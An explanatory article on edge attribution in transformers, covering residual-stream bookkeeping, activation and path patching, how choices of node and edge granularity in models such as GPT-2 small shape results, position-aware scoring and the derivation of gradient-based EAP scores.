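# Edge attribution in transformers and the choice of granularity for locating a learned signal

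## Background: how a signal travels through a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. It has many layers, and a standard layer consists of an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Edge attribution methods treat these components as points in a graph and estimate how much each edge, or connection between them, contributes to a behaviour, such as completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

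Edge attribution aims at localization, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour, leaving aside what those parts compute. The results tend to show either that the behaviour depends on a few parts or that it is spread through the network. It is hard to tell whether such a result reflects the model itself or the way a researcher chose to represent it as a graph, and the difficulty starts with how information moves through a transformer.

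### The residual stream is a running sum

At each token position the network keeps a vector. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Every attention head and every MLP takes the current vector as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, write the attention half of the update like this: if $x_i$ enters attention block $i$ and $h_{i,j}$ is head $j$ in that block, the stream afterwards is

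$$x_i + \sum_j h_{i,j}(x_i).$$

The MLP then reads that new total and adds its own output in the same way.

Textbooks usually describe the attention block as stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that splitting this matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head. Both descriptions give identical numbers, but the sum lets researchers discuss a single head's contribution.

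Because each component adds its output to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 20 therefore receives the output of a head in layer 3 as a separate term in its input, and nothing in layers 4 to 19 has to pass it on. Elhage and colleagues describe this direct link with "virtual weights", the product of the matrix with which the earlier layer writes and the matrix with which the later layer reads. This product gives the strength of the link. In principle, such a link exists between any component and every component after it.

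In principle, each component can read the output of every earlier one through the residual stream, but many of these links carry almost no signal. A head typically works with 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream has hundreds in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so two heads can easily use separate subspaces and never interact. Layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues left out of their toy models along with MLPs, adds a complication. It rescales the whole vector before a component reads it, so a very large contribution from one component shrinks the others' contributions to later components' inputs. The outputs add exactly in the stream, but a later component's response to the sum does not split neatly into one response per output.

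### Nodes and edges in a two-layer network

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a small example that shows the whole construction. Take a network with two layers, and let each layer be a single function, $f_0$ and then $f_1$. The stream after the first layer is $A(x) = x + f_0(x)$, and the output is

$$G(x) = A(x) + f_1(A(x)) = x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big).$$

The functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ are nodes, which read from the residual stream and write to it. The input and the output are the endpoints of the graph. An edge is the contribution of one node's output to the input of one later node. In the formula, $f_0$ receives $x$, $f_1$ receives $x$ and $f_0(x)$, and the output receives $x$, $f_0(x)$ and the result of $f_1$. These six edges form four routes from input to output: direct, through $f_0$ only, through $f_1$ only, and through both.

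In general nobody can split $f_1(x + f_0(x))$ into a part due to $x$ and a part due to $f_0(x)$, since $f_1$ is nonlinear. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues get round this by giving each route its own copy of the input:

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

When all four copies are equal, this is the original network. We can then give $x_3$ alone a different input. If the output does not change, $f_1$ was not using what $f_0$ wrote, at least on those inputs.

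The same bookkeeping extends to a full-sized model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a node $v$ as the sum of the outputs $z_u$ of all nodes $u$ with an edge to it:

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_{u \to v} z_u.$$

The edge from $u$ to $v$ is one term in that sum. The vector $z_u$ is also part of the input of every other later node, so changing the node $u$ changes all its outgoing edges together, while changing the edge directly changes only the input of $v$. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example where this matters. Component A may influence C only through B, or it may influence C directly while B also takes input from A and boosts or cancels the effect. Intervening on A as a whole gives the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires intervening on the single edge from A to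 C.

The same network can be drawn as different graphs. Suppose $f_0$ is an attention block with two heads, so that $f_0 = h_1 + h_2$. We can redraw the network with $h_1$ and $h_2$ as separate nodes, which splits the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ into two without changing what the network computes. The granularity of an analysis is the size and kind of unit that receives a score. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the choices that researchers make before they run any experiment. Nodes may be heads and MLPs, individual neurons, or a separate copy of each component for every token position. A head can also be divided by its inputs, since its query and key inputs determine which positions it attends to and its value input determines what it moves from there. Letting edges skip layers is also a convention,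 though the additive stream justifies it well. Conmy and colleagues observe that a researcher's choice of connections determines which effects count as direct and which as mediated.

### A learned signal is a difference between two runs

A single pass through the model combines many things, including the text's language, grammar and topic, and the fact the prompt asks for. To isolate one of these, researchers compare a clean run, which shows the behaviour, with a corrupted run, which does not. Despite its name, the corrupted run is often an ordinary one. A learned signal is a difference in computation between the two runs that training or a trained vector produces and that changes the output. Different activations alone are not enough. An untrained network would also compute different activations for "Eiffel Tower" and "Colosseum", but it would not use that difference to output "Paris" for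 one and "Rome" for the other.

The most common contrast uses two inputs that differ in one fact. What the comparison can find depends on the second input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out components that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" picks out components that track the language, but may miss the components that recall the fact, because both runs use them in the same way.

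The contrast can even change how concentrated a signal looks when the model and the behaviour stay the same. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) re-examined a well-known claim that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLPs. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the run as the original work had, by adding random noise to the embedding of the subject. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, the peak no longer stood out. Across their settings, it was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use, but their evidence for this is tentative. They do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping gave sharper results than noise.

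A second kind of comparison keeps the input fixed and, in one run, adds a steering vector to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. At a chosen layer $\ell$ the stream $h^\ell$ becomes $h^\ell + \alpha s$, where $s$ is the vector and $\alpha$ its strength. In *What Drives Representation Steering*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that make a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. They built one by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, and trained others by gradient descent. By default they treat the steered run as clean and the unsteered run as corrupted. The two runs are identical before layer $\ell$, so only later edges can carry the difference.

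The third contrast compares runs on the same input before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A LoRA adapter makes this easy because it leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The tuned model uses $W + BA$, so a researcher can switch the addition on for one run and off for the other. Unlike in the other two contrasts, the runs use different weights. Copying an activation from the tuned model into the base model tests whether the rest of the base model can produce the new behaviour from that activation. Copying the base model's activation into the tuned model tests whether the tuned model still shows the behaviour without its own activation at that point.

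### Where a signal is stored and where it is carried

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while edge attribution measures activations, the vectors that nodes pass to each other on a particular input. The two-layer network shows why weights and activations should not be confused, though it is easy to do so.

Suppose fine-tuning changes only the weights of $f_0$. The output of $f_1$ will still differ between the two runs, because its input differs. The change is stored in one node, but every edge downstream of that node may carry it. Now suppose fine-tuning changes only $f_1$, which learns to respond to something $f_0$ already wrote. The output of $f_0$ is then the same in both runs, so replacing it with its counterpart from the other run changes nothing. The edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ gets a score of zero, even though the new behaviour might disappear if the output of $f_0$ were deleted.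 A steering vector is a more extreme case, because none of the model's weights store it and it is carried from layer $\ell$ onwards.

An edge score traces where a difference travels, but it does not list everything the behaviour depends on or identify the weights that hold it. Zhang and Nanda mention earlier work that used interventions on activations to learn which weights store facts, but going from activations to weights needs an extra inferential step. More generally, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) note in *Unboxing the Black Box*, a survey of the field, that an intervention's effect on the output is not enough to establish a component as meaningful.

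### One activation patch, step by step

To say that a difference "changes the output", one needs a number for the output. The usual choice is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. If $r$ is the answer in the clean run and $r'$ the answer in the corrupted run, then

$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(r) - \text{logit}(r').$$

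Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference on sentences that introduce two people, say Mary and John, and break off as John is handing something over, so that the correct continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied model with 12 layers, had an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name across 100,000 examples. It gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of them, although the average probability of the correct name was only 49%.

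Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the logit difference suits a residual stream. Each logit is a linear function of the final stream (up to layer normalisation), so a component that adds 1 to the logit difference does so regardless of what other components add. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise the logits of both names equally. Its weakness is that the corrupted run usually gives $r'$ a high score, so any patch that damages the model can lower that score and look like a partial success.

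Activation patching runs the model on two prompts, replaces an activation in one run with its value from the other, and measures the change in output. For example, if the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", then $r$ is "Paris" and $r'$ is "Rome".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the output $z_u^{\text{cl}}$ of every node $u$. Record the logit difference, $\text{LD}_{\text{cl}}$.
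2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record $\text{LD}_{*}$.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one node with $z_u^{\text{cl}}$. Let the model recompute everything after it, and record $\text{LD}_{\text{pt}}$.

Zhang and Nanda report the effect as a share of the full gap between the runs:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{pt}} - \text{LD}_{*}}{\text{LD}_{\text{cl}} - \text{LD}_{*}}.$$

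With invented numbers: if the clean run gives $+5$, the corrupted run $-3$ and the patched run $-1$, the node restores $2/8$, or a quarter, of the effect. To patch an edge, one makes the replacement in the input of a single later node $v$ and leaves $u$'s other readers alone:

$$\text{in}_v = \text{in}_v^{*} - z_u^{*} + z_u^{\text{cl}}.$$

A component can matter to a behaviour even when patching it has zero effect. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, component C produces the behaviour only when components A and B are both in their clean state. Patching clean A into the corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, and the same goes for B. Only C shows an effect. This is a counterexample to *PatchLens* (2026), a presentation of these tools for non-experts, which describes a zero as meaning "the information is somewhere else". Patching corrupted values into the clean run instead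 shows an effect for all three components. If either A or B were enough for C to produce the behaviour, the two results would swap. Patching in clean values tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in corrupted values tests whether it is necessary to maintain it, so a count of "important" nodes can be one or three for the same mechanism.

### From single patches to scores for every edge

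Elhage and colleagues set out the additive account of the residual stream in 2021. A year later, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which lets a replaced activation reach only chosen later components, and used it with other tools to trace 26 attention heads behind the Mary-and-John task. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching in 2023 to any set of routes through a network. All this took a lot of manual work, and in the same year Conmy and colleagues automated part of it with ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, deleting each edge whose removal changes the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. The remaining edges form a circuit, a subgraph that supposedly accounts for the behaviour. ACDC becomes slow on large models because it needs a separate forward pass for each edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms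 Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced these tests with an estimate from gradients, which scores all edges using two forward passes and one backward pass.

When scoring every edge takes little compute, researchers can study how a signal is distributed across a whole model, but they can also easily misread the results. Cheng and colleagues, for example, needed about 900 edges, roughly a tenth of those they considered in Gemma 2 2B, to recover 85% of the steering effect. They took this as evidence of a targeted subnetwork, but someone else might conclude from the same result that the signal is spread out.

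In the two-layer network, the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ might account for 60% of an effect. If $f_0$ is split into twelve heads that contribute equally, and their effects add, the finer graph shows twelve scores of 5% each, which look like a distributed signal when plotted. If one head accounts for the whole effect of $f_0$, the finer graph shows one score of 60% and eleven zeros. The coarse graph is the same in both cases, so only the finer graph distinguishes them. But dividing any evenly built block into twelve pieces would also produce twelve small scores. Many small scores may therefore reflect how the model distributes the signal, or only the researcher's choice of small units.

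## Choosing the units, from whole sublayers to single edges

Anyone who scores the parts of a model has to decide whether to score nodes or edges, and how finely to divide the model. These decisions are separate, but they often look like one because most papers that score edges also split attention blocks into heads. GPT-2 small has 24 sublayers. At this coarse level, a researcher can score the 24 nodes or the 325 edges that connect them with each other, the embedding and the output. Splitting the attention blocks into heads gives 156 nodes or 32,491 edges. A researcher can also divide the model much more finely, into single neurons, and still score only nodes.

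The choice between nodes and edges matters even when the fineness stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to find circuits for a copying task in five models from the open Pythia family. In this task, the model has to output D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. When they tested the circuits by keeping every outgoing edge of any node that was the source of at least one circuit edge, including edges ACDC had discarded, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the circuit's own edges.

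### Counting the edges in GPT-2 small

At sublayer level the graph has an embedding, 12 attention blocks, 12 MLP blocks and an output, which makes 26 nodes. They run in a fixed order, with each layer's attention block before its MLP, and every node can feed every later one. The number of edges is therefore the number of pairs:

$$\frac{26 \times 25}{2} = 325.$$

At head level there are $1 + 144 + 12 + 1 = 158$ nodes. Counting pairs no longer works, because the 12 heads of a layer run in parallel and cannot feed each other. Each head also has three inputs, called query, key and value, and an earlier node has a separate edge to each of them. It is easiest to count by the node that receives the edge. Number the layers $l = 0$ to $11$. Each layer contains 13 nodes, so a head in layer $l$ has $1 + 13l$ nodes before it, and the edges into heads number

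$$12 \times 3 \times \sum_{l=0}^{11} (1 + 13l) = 36 \times 870 = 31{,}320.$$

An MLP has one input, but it also reads from the 12 heads of its own layer:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{11} (13 + 13l) = 1{,}014.$$

The output reads from all 157 other nodes. The total is $31{,}320 + 1{,}014 + 157 = 32{,}491$.

Hanna and colleagues give the same total, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes scoring all 32,491 edges of a "156-node" graph, where the 156 excludes the embedding and the output. The same counting method gives about 3.88 million edges for a model with 40 layers of 40 heads, which is the figure for CodeLlama-13B in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). In that paper, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues also point out that the number of edges grows with the square of the number of nodes.

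The jump from 325 to 32,491 combines two changes, and one can make either without the other:

| | One input per attention unit | Separate query, key and value inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention blocks | 325 | 613 |
| Individual heads | 11,611 | 32,491 |

Splitting sublayers into heads multiplies some edges far more than others. An edge from one attention block to a later one becomes $12 \times 36 = 432$ edges, since each of 12 heads can write to three inputs on each of 12 later heads. An edge from an MLP to an attention block becomes 36, and an edge from one MLP to another stays a single edge. The 66 attention-to-attention edges make up a fifth of the edges in the sublayer graph, but at head level they become 28,512 edges, or 88% of the total. A researcher who finds that most of the top-scoring edges run between attention heads should compare their share with 88% before concluding that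 the behaviour depends mainly on attention.

Percentages of such large totals can also mislead. For a task on Boolean expressions, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits in CodeLlama-13B that matched the full model with 0.04% of its 3.88 million edges. That is about 1,550 edges, nearly as many as the model's 1,640 heads and MLPs.

### Sublayers and heads

The coarsest common option is one score per sublayer, which shows at what depth a signal matters and whether attention or an MLP carries it. These scores don't require approximation, because patching all 24 sublayers of GPT-2 small directly takes only 24 forward passes per prompt pair. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, also recommend ordinary patching at this level. They suspect that gradient estimates work worse on whole layers, because replacing a large component makes a bigger change, to which the network responds less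 linearly.

A sublayer score hides what happens inside the block. If one head pushes towards the answer and another pushes against it, the score reflects only the difference. The score also doesn't show what the block is doing. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) provides an example from Mamba, a recurrent architecture whose layers, like a transformer's, read from a residual stream and add their outputs to it, so the same kind of graph applies. On a three-name version of the Mary-and-John task, patching the inputs of Mamba's 48 layers pointed to layers 0 and 39. The researchers then stopped every layer from moving the relevant information between tokens and restored this ability one layer at a time, always choosing the layer that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was in every resulting set of restored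 layers, while layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. Layer 0 evidently matters mostly for what it does to each token in place, which its layer score could not have shown.

Edges between sublayers also show the route an effect takes. With 325 of them, we can still patch each one individually and test whether the MLP in layer 3 affects the output directly or through the attention block in layer 9. These edges do not show which heads in layer 9 are involved.

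The 156 scores for individual heads and MLPs show which head matters but not which later component uses its output, so neither option is simply finer than the other. Heads may also not be natural units. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) cites earlier findings that a head often mixes several unrelated functions, and searches for circuits at several granularities in one optimisation so that researchers don't have to choose a level in advance.

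Edges between heads identify both a head and the components that read its output. Patching each edge separately in GPT-2 small would take 32,491 forward passes per prompt pair, so most researchers estimate the effects with gradients at this granularity.

### Query, key and value inputs

Splitting a head's input in three makes it possible to tell whether a signal changes where the head looks or what it finds there. At token position $t$, a head's output is

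$$z_t = W_O\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_t K_t^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_t\right).$$

Here $q_t$ is the query vector at the current position, $K_t$ and $V_t$ hold the key and value vectors of all positions up to $t$, and $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The head compares the query with each key to get a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, called the attention pattern. The head then averages the values using these weights, and $W_O$ writes the result back to the residual stream.

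An edge into a head's query or key input changes only its attention weights, while an edge into its value input changes only the values that those weights combine. For example, in the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for the Mary-and-John task, some heads act mainly on the queries of later heads, which then attend less to the name that occurred twice. If each head had one combined input, the edge from the earlier head to the later one would look the same as an edge that supplied the name itself.

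The graph with 613 edges separates the query, key and value inputs of each attention block without splitting the block into heads. It is often a sensible place to start. If the signal enters a block almost entirely through the value input, there is less reason to study attention patterns.

A low query score can be misleading because, as Kramár and colleagues note, some prompt pairs leave a head's query unchanged, so patching it has almost no effect. They therefore score the head's output as well as its queries, keys and values. Gradient estimates are also least reliable for queries and keys, since the softmax responds very little to small changes once almost all the attention is on one token.

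### Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

Neurons, the individual hidden units of an MLP, are a finer choice of node than heads or whole MLPs. Scoring them can take little compute, because one backward pass yields the gradients for all of them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding circuits, reports a neuron-level search over 1,179,648 units in Llama-3.2-1B that took about as much compute as a search over larger components. The resulting circuit preserved the full effect when the other units took their corrupted values, but only 24% of it when they were set to zero, compared with 35% for the circuit of larger components. It also kept 825,754 units, or 70% of the total, so although it may be faithful, it cannot show that a signal sits in a few places.

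Checking neurons by direct patching takes far more computation. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, one for each neuron at each position, and each would need its own forward pass. Splitting MLPs into neurons increases the number of edges even faster than the number of nodes. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so its 66 MLP-to-MLP edges would become about 623 million.

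Scoring individual neurons can show that only a small part of an MLP is responsible for an effect, which a single score for the whole block hides. However, a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also found that neuron circuits can vary from one example to the next.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find better units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Many features respond to something a person can describe, such as the names of aunts and uncles. There are usually many more features than neurons, but most are inactive at any given token. Kramár and colleagues mention autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features for 500 neurons, which leaves fewer units to test. However, researchers have to train the autoencoder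 first, and the units then depend on a second model. Whatever that model fails to reconstruct goes into an error term that nobody can interpret.

Even a graph of features can miss the main step of a computation if it ignores queries and keys. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe this problem in earlier graphs from Anthropic. Those graphs treated attention patterns as fixed, which made interactions between features linear but did not show why the model formed those patterns. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph for this prompt had a strong edge from the "Sally" features on the earlier token to the output "Sally". This edge is correct, but it does not explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to another word.

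Their remedy uses the fact that, before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the residual stream at two positions:

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k.$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the stream at the query and key positions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If each $x$ is a sum of features, the product expands into one term for every pair of features, plus bias and error terms. For "Sally", the largest terms suggested that the important heads attended to names in general, and especially to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side of selected heads (between 3% and 10% of all heads). The model then produced generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

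In another of their examples, the identity of the head carried most of the information. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. In both cases the decisive features received strong input from fairly generic features on the word "banana", which did not explain the different answers. But the edges ran through different heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it did not. A finer set of nodes would not have been enough to show this difference, which only appeared once the researchers recorded which heads carried each edge.

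One can divide even a single edge between two heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) pairs each edge with singular vectors, which are directions from the decomposition of a weight matrix, and treats these vectors as the separate "channels" through which components communicate.

### Splitting scores by token position

All of these units exist at every token of a prompt. An edge from a head in layer 3 to an MLP in layer 5 carries a different vector at each position, and it may matter at only one of them. The standard gradient methods compute a contribution for each position and add them up, so each edge gets a single score across all positions.

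Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two problems with summing an edge's scores across tokens. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of 0 and ranks at the bottom, although it may be the most important edge in the model. The sum can also favour edges with small effects at many tokens. For example, an edge that scores 2 at one token and 0 at another ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both.

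The way scores are combined across positions affects which edges of GPT-2 small rank highest on the Mary-and-John task. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Ranking edges by their largest score at any position, rather than by the sum of absolute scores, changed 17.5%. Repeating one method on different subsets of the data changed only about 4%, so most of the disagreement was not noise.

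Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) gives each component a separate copy at every token position. Information moves between positions only inside attention heads, so the graph needs additional edges that connect a head at one position with the same head at another. To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces a single query, key or value vector with its corrupted counterpart, recomputes the head's output and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. For one version of the Mary-and-John task, the graph for GPT-2 small has an average of about 593,000 edges, 18 times the usual number, and the graph for Llama-3-8B has 25.7 million.

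Averaging such scores over many prompts is only straightforward if the fifth token plays the same role in all of them. In real data it rarely does. PEAP therefore uses a schema, an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" might carry the label "Subject", and "Black Plague" in another prompt would have the same label despite being longer. Each span then counts as one position. If $e$ is an edge between two spans, its score is

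$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e'),$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $f_x(e)$ contains all the token-level edges of prompt $x$ that run between those spans, and $g_x$ is their score. After choosing a circuit from these averages, the researchers translate it back into token-level edges for each prompt and test its faithfulness.

The experiments used GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B on three tasks, which were the Mary-and-John sentences, a test of gender bias in linking pronouns to professions, and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the model should continue with a number above 41. On all three tasks, position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, they matched the faithfulness of ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude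 fewer edges.

Some of that saving comes from how edges are counted. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position or at none, so an edge that matters at only one token of a 17-token prompt is counted 17 times. A position-aware circuit can drop the other 16 even if both methods agree on which edge is important. The changes in the rankings suggest that PEAP also selects different edges, but the difference in circuit size alone does not measure that.

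Choosing a schema also means choosing a granularity, because scores within a span are still added together. Haklay and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write schemas with and without a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the studied model. For Greater-Than, the schema written with the mask split the start year into its first two and last two digits, as the human-written one did. The schema written without the mask put all four digits in one span, and small circuits were less faithful, although larger ones did better. Schemas also require the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so the Mary-and-John data had to be divided into sentences that introduce Mary first and sentences that introduce John first.

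Ensign and Garriga-Alonso made a simpler position-aware version for Mamba by leaving out the sum over tokens. Each edge gets one score per position, but the scores don't show how information moves between tokens, because that happens inside the layers. Although the smallest set of edges that reached 85% accuracy included connections from layer 39 at many tokens, almost everything the task needs from that layer is in its output at the last token. The connections had very low scores, and removing all of layer 39's connections except those at the final token lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Either the removed connections were mostly spurious or the model has a backup for them.

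### Matching the unit to the question

Coarser units can be more useful than single edges. For example, someone choosing which layers to adapt with LoRA will attach adapters to the weight matrices of whole sublayers, so they would have to add up the scores of 32,491 edges by sublayer first.

| Question | Unit to score | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers should be adapted? | Whole sublayers | Whether training those weights produces the behaviour |
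| Does an early block act on the output directly or through a later block? | Edges between sublayers | Which heads are involved |
| Which head moves the information? | Heads, then head-level edges to find what reads from them | What the head is moving |
| Does the signal change attention patterns or attended content? | Edges with separate query, key and value inputs, for whole blocks first and then for heads | Which property of the text the head responds to |
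| Does a small part of an MLP do the work? | Neurons | What each neuron represents |
| Which concept directs or passes through a head? | Sparse-autoencoder features, with query-key terms and a record of the heads involved | Anything in the autoencoder's error term |
| At which word does the signal matter? | Any of these units, split by token or by span | Differences between tokens in the same span |

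## Scoring every edge with gradients

After choosing the units, a researcher scores every edge in the graph. The most direct way is to patch each edge and measure how the output changes. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead uses gradients to estimate these changes for all edges at once.

### Patching one edge exactly

The activation patching example above copied clean activations into the corrupted run. EAP usually estimates the effect of the opposite patch, which corrupts a single edge in the clean run. For the edge from $u$ to $v$, the input of $v$ becomes $\text{in}_v^{\text{cl}} - z_u^{\text{cl}} + z_u^{*}$, where $z_u^{\text{cl}}$ and $z_u^{*}$ are the outputs of $u$ in the clean and corrupted runs. The model then recomputes everything from $v$ onwards.

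The exact effect of the edge is

$$\Delta(u,v) = M_{u \to v} - M_{\text{cl}},$$

where $M$ is the metric (a number computed from the output, such as the logit difference), $M_{\text{cl}}$ is its value in the clean run and $M_{u \to v}$ is its value after the patch. If $\Delta$ is negative, corrupting the edge lowered the metric, so the edge was supporting the behaviour. A positive $\Delta$ means that the edge was working against it.

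Patching all of $u$'s outgoing edges together is the same as patching the node $u$. However, the effects of patching each edge separately may not add up to the effect of patching the node, because two components that read from $u$ may interact later in the network.

When several edges are patched in one run, an earlier patch may already have changed the output of $u$, so one has to subtract its current output instead of its clean one. *How To Do Patching Fast* introduces AutoCircuit, a software library that stores the corrupted outputs of all nodes in one array and their current outputs in another. For each selected edge, the library adds the source node's corrupted output minus its current output to the input of the destination node. A single forward pass can therefore patch any set of edges together, but measuring the separate effect of each edge still takes one pass per edge.

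### Path patching

Path patching restricts a change to chosen routes through the network, which may run through several components. In the version Wang and colleagues introduced, the researcher picks one sending head and one or more receivers, then replaces the sending head's output with its value from a different prompt. This change can reach the receivers through the residual stream and MLPs, but not through other attention heads. The model then recomputes everything after the receivers as usual.

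Wang and colleagues used this to trace the Mary-and-John circuit backwards from the output. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, and first patched the path from each head to the logits. Patching this path greatly lowered the logit difference for three heads in layers 9 and 10, and greatly raised it for two others in layers 10 and 11. They then repeated the procedure with the queries of the first three heads as the receivers, which led them to four earlier heads.

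Their analysis lets paths run through MLPs, so it counts an effect that goes from one head through an MLP to another head as direct. In an edge graph, the same effect passes through two edges, one into the MLP and one out of it.

The more general method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gives every route its own copy of the input, as in the two-layer network above, so it can express claims that no set of edges can. Suppose head $A_1$ affects only head $B_1$, head $A_2$ affects only head $B_2$, and both effects pass through the same MLP. A circuit with the four edges into and out of the MLP also contains the route from $A_1$ to $B_2$. Path patching can exclude that route by computing the MLP twice with different inputs.

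A route through GPT-2 small can use or skip each of the 24 sublayers, so there are $2^{24}$ routes, or about 16.8 million, compared with 325 edges. Because there are so many routes, researchers use path patching mostly to test specific hypotheses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text, in a two-layer model without MLPs. They started with a simple textbook account, in which the two heads responsible read their queries and values directly from the tokens and their keys from a single earlier head. Keeping only those routes explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes through other first-layer heads, restricted to the relevant tokens, raised this to 48.6%. The account of the value inputs improved from 64.1% to 86.2%, but the account of the keys barely improved, so the researchers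 knew to look at the keys next.

### Deriving the EAP score

EAP replaces the exact effect of an edge with a linear estimate. Hold the clean run fixed and vary only the vector that the edge from $u$ to $v$ carries. Call this vector $z$, and let $f(z)$ be the metric that results. The exact effect is then $f(z_u^{*}) - f(z_u^{\text{cl}})$. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates $f$ by its tangent at the clean value:

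$$f(z_u^{*}) \approx f(z_u^{\text{cl}}) + (z_u^{*} - z_u^{\text{cl}})^\top \nabla f(z_u^{\text{cl}}).$$

The input of $v$ is a sum in which $z$ is one term, so a small change in $z$ changes the input of $v$ by exactly the same amount. The gradient of $f$ is therefore the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of $v$, which gives the EAP score:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z_u^{*} - z_u^{\text{cl}})^\top \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{\text{clean}}.$$

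Both factors are vectors with one entry for each dimension of the residual stream, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small. The first is the difference between the corrupted and clean outputs of $u$. Each entry of the second measures how fast the metric would change if that entry of $v$'s input increased slightly and all later components responded. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. An edge scores near zero if $u$'s output is the same in both runs, if the metric is insensitive to $v$'s input, or if $u$'s output changes only in directions $v$ does not respond to.

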